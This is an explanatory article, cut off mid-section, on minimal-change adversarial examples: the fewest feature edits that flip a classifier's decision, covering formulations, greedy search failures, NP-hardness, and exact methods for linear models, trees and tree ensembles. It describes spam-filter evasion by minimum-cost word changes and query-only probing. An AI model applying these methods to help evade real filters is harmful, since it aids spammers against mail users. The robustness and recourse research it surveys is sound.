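# Minimal-change adversarial examples: finding the fewest input changes that flip a classifier's decision

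## What it means to change as few inputs as possible

A minimal-change adversarial example is an input that differs from an ordinary one in as few places as possible but gets a different decision from a machine-learning model. The places may be pixels in a photograph, words in a film review or entries in a loan application. Researchers search for such inputs mostly to find out how fragile a model is. If recolouring three pixels changes the model's label from "cat" to "truck", the decision depends far too much on those pixels. The search also provides a kind of explanation, because the shortest list of changes that would have reversed a decision points to what the decision depended on.

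A classifier f takes an input x with n features and returns one label f(x) from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for each class (usually called a logit in neural networks) and return the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class, and the decision flips when it falls below zero. Search methods tend to track the margin because the label doesn't show progress until it changes.

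Here, a small change to an input is one that alters few features, however much each of them changes. In other settings, "small" can mean that no pixel changes much, or that the total change is low. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to notice adversarial examples in image classification. Szegedy's group found that a small change to a picture, often too small to see, could move it into another class. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that a related problem had appeared earlier in spam filtering.

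### The problem

Write d for the perturbation, the list of changes that someone adds to x. The l0 count of d, written ‖d‖₀, is the number of its non-zero entries. The minimum-change problem is then:

minimise ‖d‖₀ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x) and x + d ∈ C

The set C contains the valid inputs. For images, the only constraint is usually that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For words or categories, "adding" d means substituting one symbol for another. Many papers call ‖d‖₀ the l0 norm, but it is not a true norm because it stays the same when d is doubled, whereas a norm would double.

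Definitions of a flip vary. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) requires the new label to differ from the true label rather than from the model's current one, so an image the model already misclassifies needs no changes. In a targeted search, the new label must be one particular class. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima over all the other classes, so one slow way to compute it is to find the targeted minimum for each of them.

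A change to only a few pixels can still be easy to see. Croce and Hein show an image in which their search altered only 0.04% of the pixels, yet the altered pixels stand out clearly because the problem above allows a pixel to go from dark green to pure white. Keeping the changes invisible as well as few requires adding a limit to C on how far each value may move.

### Choosing the features and choosing their values

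Solving the problem requires choosing the support, which is the set of features that d changes, and choosing values for those features. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the two choices by writing d = p ⊙ m, where m is a mask of zeros and ones that marks the changed pixels, p holds the amount of change at each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The idea comes from *SAIF* (2022), an earlier attack that also separates mask and perturbation but limits how much each pixel can change.

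When a model has usable gradients, choosing the new values is easier than choosing which inputs to change (the support). Each value only has to stay within its own range, regardless of the others, so a search can adjust all of them together in small steps that lower the margin. The search may still stop at a poor local optimum, but until then the gradient gives a direction for the next step. The support can't be adjusted in small steps, because each mask entry is either 0 or 1.

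The same difficulty can be seen geometrically. The inputs that differ from x in at most k features form the l0 ball of radius k. For k below n, this ball is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it. With two features and k = 1, for example, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the ball, but their midpoint (½, ½) alters two features and lies outside. Standard gradient attacks step freely and then project back onto the permitted set. This works well for convex sets, but Zhong and Liu report that it works rather badly for the l0 ball.

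When every feature is binary, the only way to change a feature is to flip it, so the only choice is which features to change (the support). Much of the theory assumes this setting, where any difficulty comes from that choice alone.

That difficulty comes largely from the number of possible supports. A 28 by 28 greyscale image, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, has 784 pixels, so it has 784 supports of one pixel, 306,936 of two, and about 2.4 × 10¹² of five. A program that checked a million supports per second would need four weeks to check those of five pixels and roughly 700 million years to check those of ten. These figures don't include the choice of new pixel values. With 256 grey levels, each support of five pixels allows about 10¹² combinations of new values.

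### Three formulations

The statement above asks for the minimum count directly. A second formulation fixes a budget k and asks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise loss(x + d) subject to ‖d‖₀ ≤ k and x + d ∈ C

The loss is any number that grows as the model gets closer to an error, for instance the margin with its sign reversed. Searches of this kind are fixed-budget attacks. The third formulation drops the hard limits and adds the two aims together, with the loss now turned round so that low values mean success:

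minimise loss(x + d) + λ‖d‖₀ subject to x + d ∈ C

where the weight λ sets the price of one more changed feature.

All three involve the same trade-off between causing misclassification and keeping the perturbation small, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) formulate in *AttackBench* as a problem with two objectives. Fixed-budget attacks favour misclassification, which gives confident errors and large perturbations. Minimum-norm attacks (the general name for searches that minimise the size of d) favour small perturbations, which barely cross the decision boundary.

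A solver for the fixed-budget question can also find the minimum number of changes. In yes/no form, the fixed-budget question is whether some change of at most k features can flip the decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this query MinimumChangeRequired and use it in place of the minimisation problem throughout. If the answer is yes for some k, it is yes for every larger k too, because "at most k" includes all the smaller changes. The minimum is therefore the smallest k for which the answer is yes. One can find it by trying each k from 1 upwards, or by binary search, which takes about ten queries for 784 pixels.

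Once we know k, the minimum number of features that must change to flip the decision, we can find which features to change. We freeze each feature in turn at its original value and check whether changing at most k unfrozen features can still flip the decision. If it can, the feature stays frozen; otherwise, we unfreeze it. After one pass through all the features, a minimum change alters exactly the features left unfrozen.

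All of this assumes a solver that is reliable when it reports that no solution exists, and most practical attacks do not have one. If a heuristic search fails at k = 4 and succeeds at k = 5, the minimum is at most 5, but it could still be 4 or fewer. Carlini and Wagner explain that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum, while a lower bound needs a proof that no change of a given size can work. A proof that k changes are never enough puts the minimum at k + 1 or more. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact minimum, but this rarely happens for large neural networks.

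Papers on the two families of attack also report their results differently. Fixed-budget papers usually give a success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds within k changes. Minimum-norm papers give the mean or median size of the changes they found, and the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Neither figure shows how far the results are from the true minimum. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues therefore rated each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of 102 tested implementations had found for the same image. This is probably the best yardstick available, but it is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A perfect rating means that no other tested implementation found a smaller perturbation, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

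The weighted sum has a difficulty of its own, namely the choice of λ. Set it too high and the cheapest option is to change nothing. Szegedy and colleagues, who measured size by Euclidean distance and not by count, solved their weighted problem again and again with different weights until they found the one that gave the closest adversarial example. For the l0 count there is a neater way out. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues use a loss that is 0 once the model misclassifies the input and at least 1 before that, and they divide the count by n so that it never exceeds 1. An input that flips the decision then never costs more than one that does not, and among the inputs that flip it the lowest count wins. With the exact count, this weighted problem has the same solutions as the original one. (Their algorithm then swaps the exact count for a smooth approximation, and the guarantee goes with it.)

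### What to count

The l0 count is ambiguous for colour images because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and a search may count changed pixels or changed values. A pixel that changes in all three channels counts as one under the first method and three under the second. Carlini and Wagner count pixels and see little meaning in a measure that lets an attacker alter one colour plane and not another. Croce and Hein also count pixels, using a formula that checks whether any channel of a pixel has changed, and so do Zhong and Liu, whose mask has one entry per pixel. But in the *σ-zero* experiments every attack may alter each value independently, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 features instead of 1,024.

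In a three-channel image, a change of 12 entries (single channel values) may affect anywhere from 4 to 12 pixels, so a median reported in one unit gives only a rough idea of the median in the other. The two minima can also belong to different changes. Suppose an image's classification flips only when one pixel changes in all three channels or when two pixels change in one channel each. The first change is the minimum by pixel count (one against two), and the second is the minimum by entry count (two against three). For any image, the minimum entry count is at least the minimum pixel count and at most three times as large, and no tighter bounds hold in general.

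The other common measures of size capture how much the inputs change rather than how many change. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and the l∞ norm is the largest single change. Suppose one perturbation moves a single pixel by 1 and another moves a hundred pixels by 0.01 each. Their l1 norms are equal, but the second is ten times smaller in l2, a hundred times smaller in l∞, and a hundred times larger in l0, the number of pixels changed. An attack that minimises l2 therefore tends to spread its changes over the whole image.

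The l1 norm is the closest convex approximation to the number of changed features, and minimising it often, but not always, gives sparse changes. Suppose a classifier's score must rise by 1. Features g and h each add 10 per unit of change but can change by at most 0.05, while feature i adds 5 per unit and can change by up to 0.2. Changing g and h to their limits gives the smallest l1 norm, with a total change of 0.1 across two features. Changing i alone by 0.2 also raises the score by 1, so that is the minimum by count. In experiments, Zhong and Liu likewise found that attacks under an l1 limit can produce perturbations that fool the model but are not sparse.

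### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has five binary features, a to e, and a score (the margin with its sign reversed) that starts at −10. The decision flips when the score rises above 0. Each change to a, d or e adds 4. Changing only b or only c adds nothing, but changing both adds 11.

| Features changed | Score | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| none | −10 | no |
| a | −6 | no |
| a, d | −2 | no |
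| a, d, e | 2 | yes |
| b | −10 | no |
| b, c | 1 | yes |

Greedy search makes the single change that gains the most at each step. It starts with a, d or e, since each gains 4 while b and c gain nothing. The same is true at the second and third steps, and the search stops at {a, d, e} with a score of 2. It never changes b, because changing b gains nothing until c has also changed.

If any one of the three changes in {a, d, e} is undone, the score falls back to −2 and the decision does not flip. The set is therefore subset-minimal, meaning that changing only some of its features could not flip the decision. It is still not the minimum, because {b, c} flips the decision with two changes. No single change raises the score by more than 4, which is too little to flip the decision, so the minimum is two.

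In general, every minimum change is subset-minimal, because if a smaller subset worked, the change would not be the minimum, but not every subset-minimal change is a minimum (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*). In practice, subset-minimality takes much less computation to check. If a set of features can flip the decision, any set containing them can too, because the extra features can keep their original values. It is therefore enough to try removing features one at a time instead of testing every subset. This requires choosing the remaining features' values afresh after each removal. A search that holds those values fixed may miss a smaller set that could flip the decision with different values.

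Greedy search can also run in reverse, starting with every feature changed and repeatedly undoing the change that reduces the score least when removed. This happens to work in the example. The full change scores 13, undoing a, d or e lowers the score by 4, and undoing b or c lowers it by 11, so the search ends at {b, c}. But reverse search is just as easy to defeat. Suppose a, d and e add nothing unless all three change, and together add 30 when they do. Undoing b or c still lowers the score by 11, but undoing a, d or e lowers it by 30, so the search undoes b and c first and again finishes with three features.

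The gap can be much larger than three changes against two. If a, d and e are replaced by a hundred features that add 0.11 each, upward greedy search changes 91 of them before the score passes 0, while changing just b and c is still enough.

### Explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. It is usually called recourse when the aim is to turn an unfavourable decision into a better one. Barceló and colleagues imagine an automated journal editor that tells a rejected author to improve the motivation and delete at least two formulas. Formally, this is the problem already stated, with a cost function replacing the l0 count. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) sets out the same constrained, weighted and budget-k versions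 for counterfactual explanations.

An attacker and a rejected applicant may both look for the fewest changes that flip a decision, but their purposes differ, and so do the inputs that count as valid. The attacker wants the model to make a mistake, so an altered photo of a cat should still show a cat. The applicant wants a correct approval through changes she can make, so advice to become ten years younger doesn't help her. An algorithm that finds minimum changes for one purpose will generally work for the other, and a proof that no fast algorithm exists will generally apply to both.

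The definition also applies to language models, although there the minimum is more of a goal. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. They define the target as the closest input with a different output, but warn against treating the edits as global minima over all possible texts.

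### Terms from complexity theory

The difficulty of finding a minimum change depends on the classifier and can be described using complexity classes. The class P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The budget-k question is in NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, because the changed input is itself the proof of a "yes" and can be checked by running the model once and counting the differences. A "no" has no obvious proof of this kind, because it is a claim about every input in the l0 ball.

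A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that lets a solver for B solve A. If A reduces to B, then B is at least as hard as A, apart from the time the translation takes. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Barceló and colleagues show that the budget-k question is in P for some simple classifiers and NP-complete for neural networks. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the minimum may still be easy to find for many individual inputs.

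An algorithm that cannot find the exact minimum may still guarantee a solution close to it. It has approximation factor c if, on every instance, its solution is at most c times as large as the smallest one. Greedy search came within a factor of 1.5 in the five-feature example, but the ratio exceeded 45 in the version with a hundred weak features, and using more and weaker features can make it arbitrarily large. Greedy search therefore has no constant approximation factor for classifiers in general.

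Finding the fewest input changes is usually compared to the set cover problem. Given a collection of elements and a list of sets that each contain some of them, the task is to pick as few sets as possible so that every element is in at least one. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, the first two sets cover everything. A greedy search picks the third set first because it is the largest, and then has to add both of the others to cover 1 and 6.

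For set cover, unlike the general minimum-change problem, greedy search is guaranteed to use at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets, where n is the number of elements and ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand elements, that is a factor of roughly 7. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no fast algorithm can do substantially better, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved it in 2014 assuming only P ≠ NP. This limit matters for classifiers because finding a minimum change for some of them requires solving set cover. If a decision flips only once several separate conditions hold, and each feature can satisfy some of the conditions, then the features are the sets, the conditions are the elements, and a minimum change is a smallest cover.

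## Linear models and single decision trees: where the exact minimum is easy

Spammers were already changing a few words to get past filters before anyone studied adversarial images. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the problem what they believed was its first systematic treatment. The filter they attack is naive Bayes, which adds up evidence word by word. Each word contributes its log odds, the logarithm of how much likelier it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks a message when the total passes a threshold. The amount by which the total exceeds the threshold is the margin, and each change the spammer makes lowers it by a fixed gain, whatever else changes. The spammer's problem is then:

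minimise the total cost of the changes subject to total gain ≥ margin, with at most one new value per feature

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. If every change costs 1, it uses the fewest possible changes.

The test of the attack used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter let through 94 of the spam messages unaltered. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, all 481 got through. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, 408 did. The spammer in this test knows every parameter of the filter, which real spammers rarely do.

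### Finding a cheap disguise by queries alone

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops that assumption. The attacker sees only whether the filter blocks a test message, and starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. The cost of a message x is Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ*|, where x* is the message the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the weight on changes to feature i. The attacker must find an accepted message whose cost is within a given factor of the minimum, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem.

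For linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can provably get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero. These features have no upper or lower limit, so the lowest-cost change alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. For Boolean features with equal costs, the attacker can provably get within a factor of 2. The search starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from x*. It then undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one new one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when no such step works.

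The factor of 2 has a short proof. Let G be the gain needed, let m be the minimum number of changes, and suppose the search has stopped with more than 2m changes. Assume first that the search's list and the minimum list have no changes in common. The m changes in the minimum list together gain at least G, so one of them gains at least G/m. Removing any one change from the search's list must leave a gain below G, or the search would have removed it. Set one change from this list aside and form m pairs from the others. Together these pairs gain less than G, so some pair gains less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the change that gains at least G/m would shorten the list and keep the message accepted, so the search can't have stopped. If the lists share some changes, the same argument works on the rest.

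The attacker doesn't have to learn the whole model to do this. That helps, because Lowd and Meek also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given Boolean feature can ever affect a linear classifier's decision.

Lowd and Meek tried the search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker found no word that mattered, and they left those runs out of the results. In the rest, the median altered message used 11% to 17% more changes than the minimum, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst used 50% more. The median number of queries per message ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, which a real mail provider would probably notice. Lowd and Meek could compare these results with the true minimum because they had the filters' weights, and finding it then takes little more than sorting the weights.

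### The exact algorithm

A linear classifier with two classes has the margin M = w·x + b, with signs chosen so that M is positive for the current decision. Suppose feature i can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ. The most that changing it can lower the margin is its gain:

gᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) if wᵢ is positive, and gᵢ = |wᵢ|(uᵢ − xᵢ) if wᵢ is negative

For a Boolean feature, the gain is wᵢ if xᵢ is 1 and −wᵢ if xᵢ is 0. If the gain is negative, flipping the feature strengthens the current decision, so the algorithm doesn't change it. The algorithm sorts the features by gain, from largest to smallest, and changes them in that order until their gains add up to more than M. If the positive gains run out first, no set of changes flips the decision.

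Take five features that range from 0 to 1, with a bias b of 0.8 and a margin of 9:

| Feature | Weight | Current value | Best new value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The largest gain is 7.2, so one change is not enough. Features 1 and 2 together gain 10.2, which flips the decision, so the minimum is two changes. Features 1 and 4 would work equally well. Sorting by weight instead of gain would put feature 3 third, although it can barely change and has the smallest gain.

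An exchange argument proves that the algorithm always finds the minimum. Suppose some set S of k features can flip the decision. Each feature contributes separately to the margin, so the best values for S achieve every feature's gain, and S works only if those gains add up to more than M. If S is not the top k features of the sorted list, it contains some feature i outside the top k and lacks some feature j in the top k, with gⱼ at least as large as gᵢ. Replacing i with j cannot reduce the total, and repeating this step turns S into the top k. So if any k features can flip the decision, the top k can, and the first k at which the sorted list succeeds is the minimum.

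Barceló and colleagues give a proof of this kind for Boolean features. The argument holds whenever each feature contributes separately, so it covers more than linear models. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply it to sums of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. For each feature, they add up the stumps that test it and find the value that lowers the total most. They then sort the features by how much they lower it. With T stumps and d features, this takes on the order of T + d log d steps.

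For more complicated functions of a single feature, finding the gain can be the hard part. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that, for models that add up one function per feature, minimum changes are exponentially harder to compute when features are continuous or take values from a large discrete range than when each has a short list of values. The sort is the same in every case, so the extra work must go into finding the gains.

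For a linear model, it makes little difference how changes are counted. To count pixels instead of entries in a colour image, one adds the gains of each pixel's three channels and sorts the pixels by that sum. With several classes, one runs the algorithm against each rival class and keeps the smallest answer. The limits on the features matter much more. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a single feature with a nonzero weight and no limit on its value can flip any linear decision. The minimum is then always 1 and doesn't measure how fragile the model is.

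### When changes have different costs

The exchange argument fails if some changes cost more than others, because the feature with the larger gain may also have the higher cost. Suppose the decision flips once the total gain exceeds 8. Feature A gains 10 at a cost of 6, and feature B gains 6 at a cost of 3. A search that sorts by gain per unit of cost takes B first (2 against about 1.7) and then has to add A, for a total cost of 9. A alone flips the decision at a cost of 6. Sorting by gain gives the right answer here but fails if there is also a feature C that gains 3 at a cost of 1, since B and C together flip the decision at a cost of 4.

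This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of different weights and values to pack into a bag with a weight limit, so as to maximize their total value. Here the packed items are the features left unchanged. Each feature's value is the cost saved by not changing it, its weight is the gain forgone, and the weight limit is the most gain that can be forgone while still flipping the decision. Knapsack is NP-hard, and Dalvi and colleagues show that finding the minimum cost camouflage is too.

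It is one of the milder NP-hard problems, though. Dalvi and colleagues round the gains to whole numbers and fill in a table F(i, w), the lowest cost of gaining at least w using only the first i features. Each entry comes from earlier ones:

F(i, w) = the smallest value of F(i − 1, w − gain) + cost, over all the options for feature i

Leaving the feature unchanged is one of the options, with zero gain and zero cost. For A and B, the target gain is 9, the first whole number above 8. With A alone, F(1, 9) and F(1, 3) are both 6. When B is added, the total cost is 6 if B is left unchanged and 6 + 3 = 9 if it is changed, so F(2, 9) is 6. The running time grows with the target gain multiplied by the total number of options, so finer rounding gives a more exact answer but takes longer. In the spam experiments, the spammer's search took under 5 milliseconds per message when every added word cost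 the same and a greedy search was enough, and about 500 milliseconds when the cost depended on word length.

Minimizing the number of changes can even be easier than minimizing their total size. Wang and colleagues prove that, for sums of decision stumps, the problem is NP-complete under any ℓp norm with finite p > 0, including ℓ1 and ℓ2. The distance a feature must move to cross a stump's threshold acts as an item's weight in a knapsack whose limit is the total distance allowed. Under the ℓ0 count, every crossing uses exactly one change, however far the feature moves, so sorting works again.

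### Recourse as an integer program

A rejected loan applicant usually faces restrictions that a spammer doesn't. She can gain a doctorate, for example, but not lose one. Ustun and colleagues handle such restrictions with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They list the permitted changes to each feature in advance. A variable vⱼₖ is 1 if she makes the kth listed change to feature j and 0 if not, and uⱼ is 1 if feature j stays as it is. The program is:

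minimise Σ cⱼₖvⱼₖ subject to Σ wⱼaⱼₖvⱼₖ ≥ −w·x and uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for every feature j

Here aⱼₖ is the size of the change, cⱼₖ is its cost, and w·x (which includes the intercept) is her current score, which is negative. The first constraint makes the new score high enough for approval, and the second allows at most one change per feature. If every cⱼₖ is 1, the program finds the minimum number of changes. In their experiments on credit datasets with 10 to 26 features, a commercial solver took under 0.1 seconds to either find a certified optimum or prove that none exists.

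Without further restrictions, sorting would give the same count. The program is more useful when features constrain one another, for example when the applicant may change at most one feature in some group. If the groups don't overlap, one can still sort, using only the best feature from each. Overlapping groups can make the problem NP-hard even if all the gains are equal. When every group is a pair, the search must find enough features with no two in the same pair. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete.

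The proofs of infeasibility are useful in themselves, because a heuristic search can't provide them. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders, Ustun and colleagues found that some of their models left people with no recourse, and traced this to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults. For people who do have recourse, the program can list several options by excluding each combination of features after it appears. One person who was refused credit could have reversed the decision by making their latest payment $790 instead of $0, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. The first option changes fewer features, but the person may well find the second easier.

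### Forcing one particular class

Finding the fewest changes that flip a linear model's decision becomes hard when there are many classes and the attacker wants a particular new one. (The derivation below does not come from the cited papers.) If any new class will do, only one other class has to outscore the current one. But for the model to choose class t, t has to outscore all the other classes at once, and a change that helps against one of them may not help against another.

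Any set cover problem can be written this way. Make one Boolean feature for each set, all starting at 0, and one rival class for each element. Fix the score of t at 0, and let the score of the rival for element e be

½ − (the number of changed features whose sets contain e)

Every score is linear in the features. Every rival class starts with a higher score than t, and raising one rival's score slightly, to 0.6, makes it the current class. A rival scores lower than t exactly when at least one changed feature covers its element. The model therefore predicts t exactly when the changed features form a cover, so the smallest change that produces t is a smallest cover.

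For the elements 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5} from the earlier example, this construction gives a classifier with three features and seven classes. Changing the third feature puts four rivals behind t but leaves those for 1 and 6 in front. Changing the first two features puts all six behind, so the minimum is two changes, though greedy search again changes all three features. If any new class will do, one change is enough. For example, if the current class is the rival for element 1, changing the first feature drops it below the rivals for 4, 5 and 6.

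The targeted problem is therefore NP-hard. Like set cover, it has no polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees an approximation factor much better than ln m, where m is the number of rival classes, unless P = NP.

Two rival classes are enough to make the problem hard if the weights can be large numbers. Suppose changing feature i gains class t aᵢ points on the first rival and L − aᵢ on the second, so that every change gains L points in total. Let t start A points behind the first rival and kL − A behind the second, and let it win ties. The two gaps add up to kL, which is exactly what k changes gain, so k changes can close both gaps only if their aᵢ add up to exactly A. Finding k numbers with a given total is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

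The nearest published result is for models that vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the budget-k question takes polynomial time for one linear model but is NP-complete for an ensemble of them, and is intractable even with only two. A vote can create the same double condition, because the decision may flip only when both models change their output.

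### Decision trees and diagrams

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch according to the answer until it reaches a leaf with a label. A free binary decision diagram works in the same way except that branches may rejoin, so several paths can share a node. "Free" means that no path tests the same feature twice. Barceló and colleagues compute the minimum change for both by working upwards from the leaves. For each node u they find mcr(u), the fewest changes needed to get from u to a leaf with a different label from the current decision:

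- At a leaf, mcr(u) is 0 if the label differs from the current decision and infinite if it is the same.
- At any other node, mcr(u) is the smaller of two numbers. One is the value of the child on the branch that x already follows, and the other is 1 plus the value of the other child.

The value at the root is the minimum change. Because each feature appears at most once on a path, the method never counts a change twice or sets a feature to two different values. It visits each node once, so its running time is linear in the number of nodes, even for a diagram with exponentially many paths.

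Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use the toy task of telling common hollyhocks from other roses. One tree for it first tests for deciduous foliage, and a plant without it is not a hollyhock. With deciduous foliage, heart-shaped leaves settle the matter in favour of hollyhock. Without heart-shaped leaves, the plant must have both large flowers and a light green stem. Suppose plant P has none of these four features and plant Q has only the last two. The tree rejects both, and the recursion looks for the fewest changes that would make it answer "hollyhock":

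| Node (from the bottom up) | mcr for P | mcr for Q |
|---|---|---|
| light green stem | 1 | 0 |
| large flowers | 2 | 0 |
| heart-shaped leaves | 1 | 0 |
| deciduous foliage (root) | 2 | 1 |

At the leaves node, P can either keep its leaf shape and make two changes further down, or make one change, to its leaf shape. Getting past the root takes one more change, so P needs two in total, to its foliage and its leaf shape. Q needs only the foliage change. A greedy search would get no guidance on P, because no single change alters the label. If changes have different weights, the recursion can add each change's weight instead of 1.

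In trees with numerical tests, the recursion can count too many changes because a path may test the same feature more than once. If a path tests whether age is above 30 and later whether it is above 50, the recursion counts two changes for a 20-year-old when one is enough. Wang and colleagues avoid this by turning each leaf into a box, the ranges of feature values that lead to it. The number of changes needed to reach a leaf is the number of features whose current values lie outside its box, and the minimum is the smallest such number over all the leaves with a different label. With n leaves and d features, this takes on the order of n × d steps. To find the fewest changes that produce a particular class, one can search only the leaves with that label.

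Features do interact in a tree. Heart-shaped leaves, for example, affect a plant's classification only if its foliage is deciduous. But every combination that matters has its own leaf in the decision tree, so an algorithm can check them all. Other models can encode far more combinations at the same size. Audemard and colleagues show that finding a closest input with the other label is NP-hard for decision lists (ordered if-then rules), forests of many trees and several other kinds of model. For these models, it can be NP-hard just to decide whether any input gets the other label, regardless of how many changes it takes. In the forced-class construction, by contrast, changing every feature always works (as long as the sets cover all the elements), but it is hard to find a small set of changes that deals with every rival. With one linear condition, sorting is enough to find the fewest changes,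 so counting changes doesn't by itself make the problem hard. The hard cases arise when features or constraints interact in more combinations than an algorithm can check one by one.

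## Tree ensembles: finding the exact minimum with an integer program

A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, often hundreds. Each leaf holds a number instead of a label, and the score f(x) is the sum of the numbers in the leaves that x reaches, one per tree. The sign of the score determines the class. In a random forest, each tree learns separately from a random sample of the data, and the trees then vote. If each vote counts as +1 or −1, the sign of the sum gives the majority. Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the sum so far, so the leaves can hold numbers of very different sizes. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) notes that tree ensembles remain among the strongest models for many tasks with tabular data.

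For a single tree, an algorithm can find the minimum change by checking each leaf. In an ensemble, the input reaches a leaf in every tree, and the decision depends on the combination of leaves. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, although most are impossible because their tests contradict one another. Sums of stumps avoid this problem because each feature contributes separately. But finding the minimum is NP-complete once several trees have two or more levels of tests, a result that Wang and colleagues credit to *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016). That paper also gives a way to compute the exact minimum for many ensembles in practice.

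### Any flip at all can be hard to find

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Kantchelian and colleagues create one feature per variable, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and one small tree per clause. For example, the clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂" is false only if x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false. Its tree tests the three features in turn and has four leaves, only one of which is reached when the clause is false. With m clauses, that leaf has the value −m and the other three have the value 1.

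If an assignment satisfies every clause, each tree contributes 1 and the score is m. If any clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees contribute at most 1 each, so the score is at most −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

This argument does not depend on distance, so even deciding whether any input gets the other label is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm that always returned some flip when one existed, however large, would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. An algorithm with any guaranteed approximation factor would have to return such a flip, so none can run in polynomial time for ensembles in general unless P = NP.

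A flip is usually easy to find, because the training data will almost always contain examples that the model puts in the other class. Finding the smallest flip is hard even when another flip is known, which can be shown by adapting the earlier set cover construction for linear models (the paper doesn't do this). Each of the m elements gets a tree instead of a rival class. The tree tests the sets containing its element one after another, and outputs −m if none of them is chosen and 1 otherwise. As long as the sets cover all the elements, changing every feature makes the total score positive and so gives a flip, but the fewest changes that do so form a smallest cover.

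Knowing that the minimum is small doesn't help much. Trying every set of k features out of n takes about nᵏ steps. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, show that for majority-vote ensembles the problem is W[1]-hard in k, even if each tree has constant size. An algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n multiplied by some function of k is therefore unlikely to exist.

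### Turning the ensemble into linear constraints

These results concern the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore write the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an integer program whose objective and constraints are linear, and solve it with a general-purpose solver. The program represents the changed input x′ by the tests it passes and the leaves it reaches.

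Every test compares one feature with a threshold, as in x′ₖ < τ. Each distinct test gets a predicate variable p, which is 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails. Identical tests in different trees share a variable. If the ensemble compares feature k with the thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, a value below one threshold is also below all the later ones, so the program needs the constraint:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K

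Together these variables determine which of K + 1 intervals contains x′ₖ. Its exact position within the interval doesn't affect any tree's output, so a continuous feature is no harder to handle than one with K + 1 possible values.

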